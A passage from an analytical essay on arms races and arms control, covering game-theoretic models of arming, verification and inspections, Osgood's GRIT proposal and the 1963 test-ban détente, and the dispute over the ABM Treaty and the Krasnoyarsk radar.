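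Better estimates would reduce both kinds of error. Averaging four independent yearly estimates halves the standard error to 5. With a threshold of 110, false alarms fall to about 2%, and A detects a build-up to 120 missiles about 98% of the time. But A has to wait four years, and averaging won't remove a mistake that its analysts repeat every year.

### Arming from fear and holding out for better terms

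The threshold model assumes that states build extra missiles because they gain from having them. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) shows that states can end up in an arms race even if almost all of them would prefer that nobody armed. Each government knows how much it wants new weapons but not how much its rival does. A small share of governments would arm in any case, and some others would arm if they thought there was even a small chance of facing one of them. That makes arming more likely, which alarms still more governments.

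Suppose that 2% of governments always arm, and that each extra percentage point of risk that the rival will arm leads another 1.5% of governments to do so. The risk is then at least 2%, which raises the share that wants to arm to 5%. That higher risk raises the share to 9.5%, then 16%, 26%, 42%, 64% and 99%, and finally to every government. If each extra point of risk led only another 0.5% to arm, the share would stop rising at 4%. Perfect counts of existing missiles would not stop the escalation in the first case, because the governments fear what their rivals will build next.

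Talk can help rivals avoid an arms race even when nobody can enforce a promise. Every government wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful, but Baliga and Sjöström describe an equilibrium in which some choose to sound aggressive. The most aggressive and the most peaceful governments send a conciliatory message, because both mainly want to reduce the chance that the rival arms. Fairly tough governments, which mainly want to match the rival's choice, send a hostile message. This makes the rival more likely to arm but removes the sender's uncertainty about what the rival will do. If governments that always arm are rare enough, such messages can reduce the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero.

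The result depends on the rivals being in a stag hunt. Talk of this kind does not help if both would gain by arming against an unarmed rival. Baliga and Sjöström say it also cannot solve a problem caused by an imperfect warning system. Talk about intentions cannot correct a radar's false alarms, although exchanging radar data might.

Historical examples show how uncertain the results of talks can be. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, but Germany took a hawkish position. In 1935, Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's, but Hitler did not intend to respect the limit. British leaders knew that they could not easily measure Germany's true strength, and they took the risk.

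States may also keep arming while they hold out for better terms. Fearon objects to treating arms control simply as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because governments must first agree on which limits to enforce. In Fearon's 1998 model, two states choose between two enforceable deals, each better for one side. Both lose from delay, but each hopes the other will give in first. In one example, holding out successfully is worth 20% more than accepting the worse deal, and both governments discount the future by 10% a year. In the least efficient equilibrium, they take a year on average to agree, or two years if they discount the future by only 5%.

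An outside observer could easily mistake this delay for Deadlock, since both sides keep building and reject every offer. The rival might also take the delay as proof of aggressive aims. Fearon points out that governments seldom negotiate seriously unless they already expect to be able to monitor and enforce a deal. Studies of actual negotiations may therefore make cheating look less important than it is, because the cases in which governments feared it most never led to negotiations.

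### Weapons that accumulate and can be used

*Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) argues that the repeated prisoner's dilemma is a misleading model of arming, and names Downs and Rocke's book among the works that use it. In the repeated game, the victim of cheating can always retaliate in the next round. But weapons accumulate from year to year, and a state that falls behind may be attacked or coerced before it can catch up.

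In Fearon's simplest model, two states can each add one unit of weapons per period. Each then sees what the other has built and decides whether to attack. An attacker wins if it has at least m times as many weapons as the defender. States that value conquest enough and are patient enough build until neither could win by adding one more unit unanswered. This stable level is the smallest whole number greater than 1/(m − 1).

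| Advantage an attacker needs (m) | Stable level for each side |
|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 3 |
| 1.25 to 1 | 5 |

No agreement can hold the states below this level, because a rival could cheat and conquer a state that kept to a lower limit, leaving it no chance to punish the cheating. Worse monitoring raises the level, since each side must be able to survive whatever its rival can build unnoticed. If an attacker needs an advantage of 1.5 to 1 and could secretly add 20 missiles, each side needs more than 40 to be safe. If the attacker could add 40, each side needs more than 80.

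The same detection threshold can therefore be safe under a high treaty limit and dangerous under a low one. Suppose an attacker needs 1.5 times as many missiles as its target. If the limit is 100 missiles each, a rival that secretly builds 20 more has 120, too few to attack successfully. If the limit is 30, the same build-up gives it 50, which is enough.

This also means that cutting arms first is sometimes dangerous. In one of Fearon's examples, two states are safe with four units each and would also be safe with three each. But a state with three could be attacked by a rival with four, so neither can risk cutting first. They have to reduce together, which they can do through formal negotiation but not through tacit bargaining. When both have many more weapons, a state can cut some on its own without inviting attack.

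The model simplifies real rivalries by assuming that states know each other's aims, never detect a build-up that did not happen, and win or lose everything in a single war. Where both sides have nuclear weapons that could survive a surprise attack, a modest numerical lead may offer an attacker little, and a state could cut back first at much less risk.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that more inspections can make an agreement unacceptable even though they improve monitoring. An inspector who counts missiles may also learn where they are, how well soldiers guard them and how to destroy them. In models like Green and Porter's, by contrast, better evidence always helps. Coe and Vaynman criticise earlier work, including Downs and Rocke's book, for taking poor monitoring for granted instead of asking why states don't improve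 it.

In one model, A wants to stop its rival B from secretly building weapons. An agreement lets both sides avoid an arms race or war, and A can share the resulting savings with B as a reward for complying. B will comply if the risk of being caught and losing that reward outweighs its expected gain from cheating. But if inspections reveal too much, A may prefer to use that information to attack B. Monitoring must therefore be good enough to deter B from cheating without making it too vulnerable to attack.

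Suppose A must be able to detect cheating by its rival B 60% of the time, but its own satellites and spies would catch it only 30% of the time. Inspections could close the gap. If B could safely allow enough access for 70% detection, a deal is possible. If anything beyond 50% would expose B to attack, no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides. Coe and Vaynman prove that without this conflict between transparency and security, some agreement would always be possible, however tempted B was to cheat.

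They find this pattern in several historical cases. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany remained weaker, while Britain resisted them for fear of revealing its own military weaknesses. The great powers managed to limit large warships, which they could count through espionage, but not armies or air forces. During the Cold War, most American and Soviet agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

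The severity of the conflict depends on the weapon and the state. Verifying a ban on producing the uranium or plutonium for nuclear bombs requires access to a few large plants, whereas verifying a ban on assembling bombs could require searches of many military bases. Opening factories to inspectors is more dangerous for a secretive government than for one whose press already reports on them. And a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less intrusive inspection than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance of power less.

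In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring can miss cheating but never produces false alarms. If false alarms were possible, a compliant state would have a further reason to accept inspections, since they could clear it of suspicion. Fear of exposure can still outweigh that reason, as it did in Iraq. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. In 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded, with little direct evidence, that the programmes were continuing. Iraq had successfully hidden weapons programmes before, so the agencies did not treat the lack of evidence as a sign of compliance. The United States invaded Iraq the following year.

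## Graduated reciprocation and the 1963 détente

Tacit bargaining requires one side to move first, but a government that distrusts its rival has good reason to wait. Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed a solution in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He described his plan, graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT), as "an arms race in reverse". One side announces a series of small concessions and carries them out without waiting for a promise in return. If the other side reciprocates, the next concessions can be larger.

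### Osgood's rules

Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, set out ten rules for the side that moves first. Four of them limit its risk:

1. Keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after a nuclear attack.
2. Keep enough conventional forces to answer a conventional attack in proportion.
3. Fit the risk of each step to the response so far. If the rival reciprocates, take a larger step next. If not, keep the steps about the same size.
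4. Vary the type and place of the steps, so that no one part of the defences becomes too weak.

Three more encourage the rival to respond:

5. Make the wish to reduce tension plain, and don't mix concessions with threats.
6. Announce each step publicly beforehand, as part of a deliberate policy.
7. Invite the rival to reciprocate, but let it decide how.

The last three make the steps believable:

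8. Carry out every announced step on schedule, whatever the rival has or hasn't promised.
9. Continue for a considerable time, even without a response.
10. Choose steps that are unambiguous and easy to verify.

Osgood included the seventh rule because he thought an exact request sounds like a demand, which implies a threat. He also thought nothing would soften a rival's attitude as much as its own voluntary concession.

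His earlier version differed somewhat. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes a rule from the 1962 book that the rival should be unable to predict the type, place or timing of a step before it is announced. The arms-control researcher Sarah Bidgood notes that the later version puts much more emphasis on protecting the first mover if the rival takes advantage. Both versions graduate concessions, whereas the approach described earlier graduates penalties, which increase with repeated offences.

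### Starting from hostility

Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat but have been defecting for years. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each gets 1 point a round, and neither has a cooperative move to copy. If A cooperates once and then goes back to copying B, they begin the familiar echo of alternating defections. If A cooperates twice in a row, it gets 0 in the first round, but B copies its cooperation in the second, and both get 3 from then on. A therefore ends the hostility by continuing to cooperate without an immediate response, as the ninth rule requires. Against a rival that always defects, A loses 1 point a round for as long as it keeps cooperating.

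Generous tit-for-tat can also escape mutual defection, because it sometimes cooperates at random after a defection, but B can't tell whether such a move was deliberate. A government following GRIT explains what it's about to do. If A announces it will close a certain base in March, B knows where and when to point its satellites, and is less likely to miss the closure or mistake it for a routine redeployment.

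B may still suspect a trick. In the political scientist Andrew Kydd's account of reassurance, a concession builds trust if a trustworthy government would make it but an exploitative one would not. Suppose that B will restrain itself if it trusts A, and that otherwise both sides will arm and get 1 point each. If A is trustworthy, it will respond to B's restraint with its own and get 3 points, so B's trust is worth 2 points to it. If A is exploitative, it will arm while B holds back and get 5 points, so B's trust is worth 4 points to it.

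If either kind of government would lose 1 point by making a gesture, B therefore learns nothing from it, since both would make it. Raising the loss equally for both doesn't help, because at 3 points only the exploitative government would have enough to gain. An exploitative government has to lose more than 4 points by making the gesture, and a trustworthy one less than 2. One of Osgood's suggestions had this quality. In a 1961 talk covered in The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he proposed making the American early-warning system work in both directions, to show that the United States did not intend to strike first. A government planning a surprise attack would lose a great deal by warning its target, while one with no such plan would lose little.

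Real gestures seldom completely distinguish trustworthy governments from exploitative ones. Suppose every trustworthy government would make a certain gesture, and so would a quarter of exploitative ones. If B starts with a 20% belief that A is trustworthy, the gesture raises it to 50%, and a second, independent one raises it to 80%. Varied steps are more likely to provide independent evidence than repetitions of one easy step.

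Osgood's safety rules, however, limit how much a step can reveal about a government's intentions, because a step small enough to be safe is often one that an exploitative government could also take without giving up much. Bidgood cites Nicholas Wheeler's related objection that nothing in GRIT ensures that a rival who reciprocates small steps will stay trustworthy when more is at stake.

### Three inspections or seven

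The test-ban talks of the early 1960s had already shown how hard it was to overcome the same distrust by negotiation. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), American officials at first usually spoke of 20 inspections a year. These were meant to cover a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year.

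The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had at first accepted about three inspections, but in late 1961 he refused any. On 19 December 1962 he wrote to President Kennedy that he would allow two or three. He said that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had described two to four as enough. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. On 1 April 1963 the United States and Britain proposed seven inspections and seven automatic seismic stations, according to an official American history from the LBJ Presidential Library (2025). The Soviet Union would not go above three of either.

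The next table shows the chance that inspectors would visit at least one secret test if they picked at random from 100 suspicious tremors.

| Inspections a year | One secret test | Ten secret tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

In practice, inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious sites first, so their chances would have been better than this. Even so, neither three nor seven inspections would have given much protection against a single test. Seven would have helped mainly against a long secret programme, which a cheat would have needed to gain a real advantage.

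Mark Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five inspections if the two sides could agree on how they would work. Khrushchev regarded more than three as spying, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. He later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. This is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. A test ban that exempted underground tests avoided it, because other countries could detect explosions in the atmosphere from a distance.

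### The exchange of 1963

The détente, or relaxation of tension, began with a speech that Kennedy gave at American University in Washington.

| Date in 1963 | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 June | Kennedy announces test-ban talks in Moscow and suspends atmospheric tests for as long as other states do the same |
| 15 June | Khrushchev welcomes the speech and says he has ordered an end to the production of strategic bombers |
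| 20 June | The two governments agree to set up the hotline, a direct link between Moscow and Washington |
| 2 July | Khrushchev accepts a ban that leaves out underground tests |
| 15 July | Talks open in Moscow, and Khrushchev withdraws his offer of inspections |
| 5 August | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty |
| 9 October | Kennedy approves the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union |
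| 10 October | The treaty enters into force |
| 17 October | With the support of both superpowers, the UN General Assembly calls on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit |

In his *American University Commencement* speech, Kennedy (1963) praised the Soviet people's achievements and warned Americans against "a distorted and desperate view of the other side". The Soviet newspaper *Izvestia* printed the full text, as the head of the US Information Agency told Kennedy in a memo that week (Murrow, 1963, *Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency*).

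The test suspension followed several of Osgood's rules. Kennedy announced it publicly, explained its purpose and left the American deterrent intact, and other countries could easily verify the suspension. It was weaker as evidence of his motives, because the United States could go on testing underground and could resume atmospheric tests if anyone else did. Even a government that wanted to exploit its rival could have made that pledge. Kennedy did take some political risk, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued in April that American superiority required tests in all environments. Khrushchev's pledge on bombers was harder to verify than the test suspension.

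Kennedy probably did not set out to test GRIT. Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), says Kennedy knew Osgood's book. Bidgood found it listed twice in the guide to Kennedy's papers, but at least one copy came from a correspondent in Michigan, and neither entry proves that Kennedy read it. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said he had not heard of GRIT until much later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

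### Was it the speech?

In his 1967 article "The Kennedy Experiment," the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these events as a partial test of the idea that gestures can reduce hostility between states and so make agreements possible. Osgood thought the experiment had worked, since each side had answered most of the other's steps with ones of roughly equal weight.

Some of those steps were under way before the experiment began. Kennedy said in his speech that the three leaders had already agreed to hold the Moscow talks and that a direct line was under discussion. The United States had suggested a limited test ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and at the end of May 1963, 34 senators proposed a resolution urging one, according to an International Atomic Energy Agency history. The speech therefore can't explain why the talks took place, but it might explain why Khrushchev accepted a limited ban on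 2 July, which he had rejected until late spring.

Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that Kennedy's speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. He said so on 26 July, the day after the negotiators initialled the treaty, when both men had reason to be gracious. Burr and Montford give the speech part of the credit for breaking the deadlock, along with secret letters between Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan.

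The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both leaders a reason to want an agreement. In *Back from the Brink*, Stephen Weil (2011) concludes that leaders are most likely to change their beliefs after such a formative event. Khrushchev's offer of inspections in December, less than two months after the crisis, fits this explanation. But the talks deadlocked again in January, so the crisis does not explain why the breakthrough came in July.

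China better explains the timing. The quarrel between Moscow and Beijing was getting worse that summer, and a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow attacking Soviet policy while Harriman negotiated there. In a telegram of 18 July, quoted by the Office of the Historian, Harriman suggested that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to join the treaty to isolate China. Kennedy also hoped to restrain China's nuclear programme. Wang (2020) recounts the historian Gordon Chang's argument that the Kennedy administration had tried from the start to divide the two communist powers, a thesis that later historians have revised.

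If Harriman was right, Khrushchev could have signed without trusting the United States any more than before. A wish to isolate China would also explain why he withdrew his offer of inspections as he accepted the limited ban, since he could isolate China without letting inspectors in. But Khrushchev did not respond to American hints about joint action against the Chinese programme, and the quarrel with China does little to explain the hotline or the bomber pledge. The wheat sale had a separate cause, a poor Soviet harvest.

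The 1958 test moratorium is a useful comparison because it came before both the Cuban crisis and the open break with China. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if other states did too. In August President Eisenhower offered a one-year halt in return. All three nuclear powers held final tests that autumn and then stopped for nearly three years. A unilateral step could therefore draw a response without the conditions of 1963, but no treaty followed. Khrushchev resumed testing in September 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin.

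The speech may therefore have hastened an agreement that both leaders already had reasons to want, but it is much less likely to have created those reasons. The crisis, the Chinese quarrel and the speech all favored an agreement, so a single case can't show how much each contributed.

### Why the steps stopped

Osgood dates the end of the experiment to November 1963, the month of Kennedy's assassination. Etzioni thought it had begun to stall earlier that autumn. In his account, the administration feared that public hopes were rising too high, West Germany was objecting more and more strongly, and an election year was approaching. The Soviet Union had also begun to offer its own initiatives, which the United States had to answer or spoil the new mood.

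Khrushchev's proposals that July included a non-aggression pact, a freeze on military budgets and limits on the forces stationed in East and West Germany. On 26 July he said that world peace required the pact, according to Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Sees Possible End to Cold War*. Harriman and his British colleague offered only token support for such ideas. GRIT lets the rival choose how to respond, but Khrushchev's choices involved Germany, where the United States could not easily act without its allies.

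The treaty also reduced the pressure for further steps. It ended the superpowers' most visible and unpopular tests, and public demand for a complete ban weakened (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). Kennedy had won the Joint Chiefs' support by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and both countries went on developing new weapons underground.

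Bunn argues that Etzioni ended his account too soon and missed initiatives that continued under President Johnson. He points to reciprocal cuts in the production of nuclear material for weapons, in military budgets and in troops in Central Europe. If Bunn is right, the exchange slowed after 1963 but didn't stop.

The treaty survived leaks from underground tests that could have started a retaliation spiral. The tests sometimes released radioactive gas and particles that crossed borders, which was a possible violation. These leaks resembled implementation errors, since neither side intended them and they left evidence abroad. According to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), State Department officials referred to Soviet "technical violations", but a gentlemen's agreement spared both superpowers public criticism. Each side had something to gain from leniency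 because it had leaks of its own to explain.

### Other evidence on GRIT

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of an announced concession from the other events of 1963. In the 1970s and 1980s the psychologist Svenn Lindskold had people play prisoner's dilemmas against partners whose moves he controlled. Partners who announced that they would cooperate and then did so generally drew more cooperation than partners who played tit-for-tat.

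Promises may lose their effect if players can exploit them without being punished. In a related experiment, a programmed opponent first answered subjects' penalties with penalties, then began promising to cooperate and keeping its promises. At first, subjects cooperated more if the opponent had matched their penalties exactly than if it had penalised them by other amounts. The difference soon faded, presumably because the opponent kept cooperating even when subjects took advantage of it. Osgood's second rule, that a side should keep the means to respond to aggression, was meant to prevent such exploitation.

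Deborah Larson identified the Austrian State Treaty of May 1955 as a diplomatic success for GRIT. The four victors of the Second World War had occupied Austria for ten years, and the Soviet Union had insisted on settling Germany's future before Austria's. Stalin's successors dropped that condition and agreed to withdraw their troops if Austria became neutral. Larson argued in a 1987 article that their unilateral concessions fit GRIT better than tit-for-tat. By Kydd's standard the concessions were also informative, because a government planning to expand westwards would have been reluctant to give up a military position in central Europe.

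The same Soviet leaders made a major disarmament offer that month, without success. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, used declassified American documents to find out why. The two sides were close to agreement on the main terms by May 1955, but the United States did not want an agreement then. The game was therefore Deadlock, which a conciliatory gesture could not have solved. Evangelista argues that GRIT concentrates on leaders' mistaken beliefs and tit-for-tat treats each state as a single actor, so both leave out the groups within a government that want more arms. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz had made a similar objection in the 1960s, in *Unilateral Initiatives*. He thought the Cold War rested on national interests as well as fear, and expected workers in arms factories to oppose concessions that threatened their jobs.

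Case studies may also mislead if scholars choose the most striking successes and failures. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman avoided this in *Three-Way Street* (1990) by studying decades of relations between the United States, the Soviet Union and China. They used data that scored each country's reported actions towards the others from hostile to cooperative. With a statistical model, they estimated how much each country's behaviour depended on its own past actions and how much on those of the other two. They found that the superpowers tended to reciprocate each other's behaviour, but each also tended to continue what it had been doing. A rival that tends to carry on as before may not respond to a single gesture, which supports Osgood's advice to keep making them. The data can't show whether the announcements and invitations he recommended made a difference, because the scores count a cooperative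 act whether or not anyone explained it.

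## The ABM Treaty and how to test for a false-alarm spiral

The Limited Test Ban Treaty survived leaks from underground tests because both governments had reasons to overlook them. Other arms treaties have ended amid accusations of cheating. A false alarm could end a treaty this way, but so could real cheating or one government's wish to leave. These causes can look much the same from outside, because the accused side usually denies the charge and makes charges of its own.

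### Four conditions and their rivals

Noise destroyed a treaty only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The evidence that set off the dispute was ambiguous or wrong.
2. Each side's later breaches answered the other's supposed ones.
3. Both sides still preferred mutual compliance to having no treaty.
4. Clarification or forgiveness could have restored the treaty.

If the first condition fails, the punished violation was real, although an excessive punishment could still start a retaliation spiral. If the second fails, nothing connects the original error to the collapse. If the third fails, a government that already wanted to leave may have used the alarm as an excuse. The fourth is the hardest to check because it concerns something that didn't happen. The best evidence is how actual attempts to explain or overlook a suspected violation turned out.

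Other explanations should leave different traces in the record.

| Explanation | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Deliberate violation | Better evidence strengthens the charge, and the accused government's own papers show that it knew |
| Changed preferences or technology | A government wants new terms, or none, even while it believes its rival is complying |
| A third power | The reasons for leaving concern a country outside the treaty, so the rival's compliance cannot remove them |
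| Domestic politics | Policy changes after elections or disputes within a government, while the rival's conduct stays much the same |

More than one of these can be true. Internal papers are better evidence than public accusations, since governments often have reasons to exaggerate in public.

### What the treaty limited

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on 26 May 1972. Both feared that if one side could shoot down incoming missiles, the other would build more missiles to get through. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, the treaty let each side defend two areas, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The treaty also banned nationwide defences and any missile-defence system based at sea, in the air, in space or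 on mobile launchers.

Large radars needed strict limits because they take years to build, and a country that already has them can add interceptors fairly quickly. Article VI(b), which a State Department briefing paper quotes, therefore allowed new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar on the border can warn of an attack, but one deep inside the country is better placed to direct a defence against it.

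Under Article XII of the ABM Treaty, each side monitored the other with its own technical means, chiefly satellites and radars. Each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or to hide what the treaty limited (treaty text, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library).

### Alarms that the commission settled

The treaty also created the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), where each government could privately tell the other what it had seen and ask for an explanation. The SCC met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either side could call an extra session. The commission also handled the Interim Agreement, a companion deal that froze the number of offensive missile launchers. The table draws on a State Department report of July 1979, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

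| Suspicion | Explanation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New silos at Soviet missile sites (1973) | They were launch-control posts | The United States gathered more intelligence, agreed, and closed the matter in 1977 |
| A Soviet air-defence radar tracking ballistic missiles (1973–74) | The Soviet Union denied testing it for missile defence | The tracking stopped soon after the complaint |
| A new Soviet ABM radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula (1975) | The site was already a test range | The two sides agreed which Soviet sites counted as test ranges |
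| 41 old Soviet launchers not dismantled on time (1976) | The Soviet Union admitted the delay | It finished the work and held back new missile submarines until then |
| Large shelters over American missile silos | They kept out the weather | The United States cut their size by almost half, then stopped using them in 1979 |
| New American PAVE PAWS radars (1978) | They gave warning of missiles launched from submarines | The Soviet Union took note of the explanation |

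The silos were a false alarm. The air-defence radar is more ambiguous. The Soviet Union may have been calibrating its test range, or may have tried something forbidden and stopped when caught. American officials could wait with little risk without deciding which, because turning that radar into part of a missile defence would have required many more tests, which they expected to detect.

One alarm, in 1975, never reached the commission. Something seemed to blind American satellites over the Soviet Union, and press reports blamed Soviet lasers, but analysts found that the satellites had detected large fires along broken gas pipelines.

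The administration that gave this favourable account was asking the Senate to approve a second arms treaty, SALT II, so it had reason to stress how well the commission worked. Sidney Graybeal also told the senators that the commission had been effective, but he was a former American commissioner himself. He thought only one of the Soviet complaints, the one about the silo shelters, was legitimate. Even allowing for this bias, the cases show that the treaty produced plenty of noise in the 1970s and that none of it led to a spiral.

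### A radar in the wrong place

In July 1983 American analysts identified a huge radar under construction at Abalakovo, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) put it about 760 kilometres from the nearest border, facing north-east across Soviet territory. Work had probably begun two to two and a half years earlier.

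The Soviet Union said the radar would track objects in space, and the treaty allowed large radars anywhere for that purpose. The radar's design was evidence against this claim. Its antennas tilted at 20 degrees, like those of Soviet early-warning radars, whereas the older Soviet satellite-tracking radars combined several angles up to 80 degrees to cover the whole sky. The radar also filled a gap in the Soviet Union's ability to detect a missile attack early.

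American officials disagreed about the radar's wider purpose. The Pentagon thought it might be an early step towards a nationwide missile defence, while CIA officials thought it could provide early warning, according to The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986). A press report in the CIA's files, *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach*, describes a classified 1984 CIA study that rejected the missile-defence theory because the radar had one face instead of four and used a frequency that nuclear explosions would disrupt. The radar violated the treaty under either explanation, since an early-warning radar was also prohibited at that location.

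Soviet papers remove most of the remaining doubt. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, dates the decision to build the radar to September 1979 and says Moscow hoped to avoid a conflict with the treaty by calling the radar a space-tracking station. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, an arms specialist on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, wrote in an internal note that the radar contradicted Article VI(b). The National Security Archive has published extracts, in which he also says the Americans had heard "numerous explanations" about space and did not believe them.

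The Soviet Union seems to have chosen the site because it was close to transport and would save money. A 1986 CIA report reached this conclusion, according to Hoffman (2010) in *The Glasnost tours*. The violation was deliberate, but it was probably not the start of a nationwide defence.

The American finding hardened over time. In 1984 the Reagan administration called the radar "almost certainly" a violation, according to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, another press report in the CIA's files, and from 1985 it dropped the qualification. The Soviet position slowly gave way:

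- In September 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov took members of Congress and journalists to the site, where they took more than 1,000 photographs.
- In October 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to construction. Secretary of State George Shultz replied that only dismantling would do. A month later, five senior Soviet officials recommended holding out for American concessions in return, as Hoffman recounts.
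- In August 1988, at a five-yearly review of the treaty, the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov privately conceded that the radar was in the wrong place. He offered to restrict its beam and allow inspections, then floated the idea of running it jointly with the United States. The American side insisted on demolition, and the review ended without agreement, according to the Office of the Historian.
- In 1989 the Soviet Union promised to demolish the radar. That October Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that it was "an open violation" and compared its size to the Egyptian pyramids (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*).

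Shevardnadze also said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this, because Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 recommendation to hold out for concessions.

### Did each side's breaches answer the other's?

The dates rule out a simple chain of retaliation between the radar and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), though the announcement of one and the discovery of the other in 1983 might suggest a spiral. In March President Reagan announced the research programme that became SDI, which aimed to defend the United States against Soviet missiles. Moscow had approved the radar more than three years earlier, and American analysts did not find it until July.

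In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a "broad interpretation" of the treaty. Under the traditional reading, the treaty banned developing or testing missile defences in space, whatever technology they used. Under the broad reading, systems based on new physical principles, such as lasers, could be developed and tested, and only deploying them required further agreement. The administration maintained that the broad reading was legally correct but promised to keep SDI within the traditional one for the time being. A presidential directive on the treaty and SDI followed on 11 October, according to the Office of the Historian. Senators led by Sam Nunn objected that the Senate had approved the treaty on the traditional reading, and Congress later withheld money for tests that would violate that reading. The Clinton administration returned to the traditional reading in 1993.

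SDI's supporters would have found the broad interpretation useful even if the Soviet Union had not built a radar at Krasnoyarsk. The violation may have made the interpretation easier to defend politically, but the main dispute was over what the treaty meant, and better monitoring could not have settled that.

The Soviet response to SDI comes closer to a spiral. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, uses Soviet archives to describe the large research programmes that Moscow approved in July 1985. They included space-based weapons and a movable missile defence, which would probably have broken the treaty if tested. But many of the projects predated SDI, and the Soviet defence industry used the American programme to get money for them. In February 1987 officials cancelled spacecraft experiments that could have looked like weapons tests. A later set of measures for getting missiles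 past American defences remained a contingency plan, partly in case the United States left the treaty. By 1987, then, Moscow was preparing for an American breach instead of committing one in return.

Soviet complaints about American radars are the other candidate. Besides PAVE PAWS, the Soviet Union had questioned a radar on Shemya Island in Alaska in the 1970s. In the 1980s it objected to new radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, because neither site is on American territory. The United States replied that it was modernising stations that already existed in 1972. At the 1988 review Soviet officials also raised a radar at Vardø, in Norway, whose emissions they said resembled those of American missile-defence radars. White House staff did not know what this radar was, and the State Department told the American delegation not to mention it in reports because it was sensitive.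 Some of these concerns may have been sincere, but the United States had not built its radars to retaliate for Krasnoyarsk.

### New definitions, then withdrawal

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, some of its early-warning radars stood in newly independent countries, and it was unclear who the other party to the treaty was. A second problem arose from the Gulf War, in which Iraq fired short-range Scud missiles at Israel and at allied forces. The United States wanted better defences against such weapons. The treaty did not limit those defences, but it forbade giving them the ability to stop long-range missiles, and it didn't define the line between the two kinds of defence.

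In September 1997 negotiators signed agreements on both questions. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan would jointly succeed the Soviet Union. Defences with interceptors slower than 3 kilometres a second would be legal as long as nobody tested them against targets that flew faster than 5 kilometres a second or farther than 3,500 kilometres. The same test limits would apply to faster interceptors, and the parties could not base those in space. But each country would still judge for itself whether its faster systems complied with the treaty. The Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, said at the signing that work on the problem was not over, according to the Arms Control Association's *SCC Parties Sign Agreements On Mulitlateralization, TMD Systems*.

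The new definitions could have prevented some false accusations, but they never took effect. Some members of Congress opposed them because they would prolong a treaty that kept the United States from defending its whole territory. By April 2000 the Clinton administration had not sent them to the Senate.

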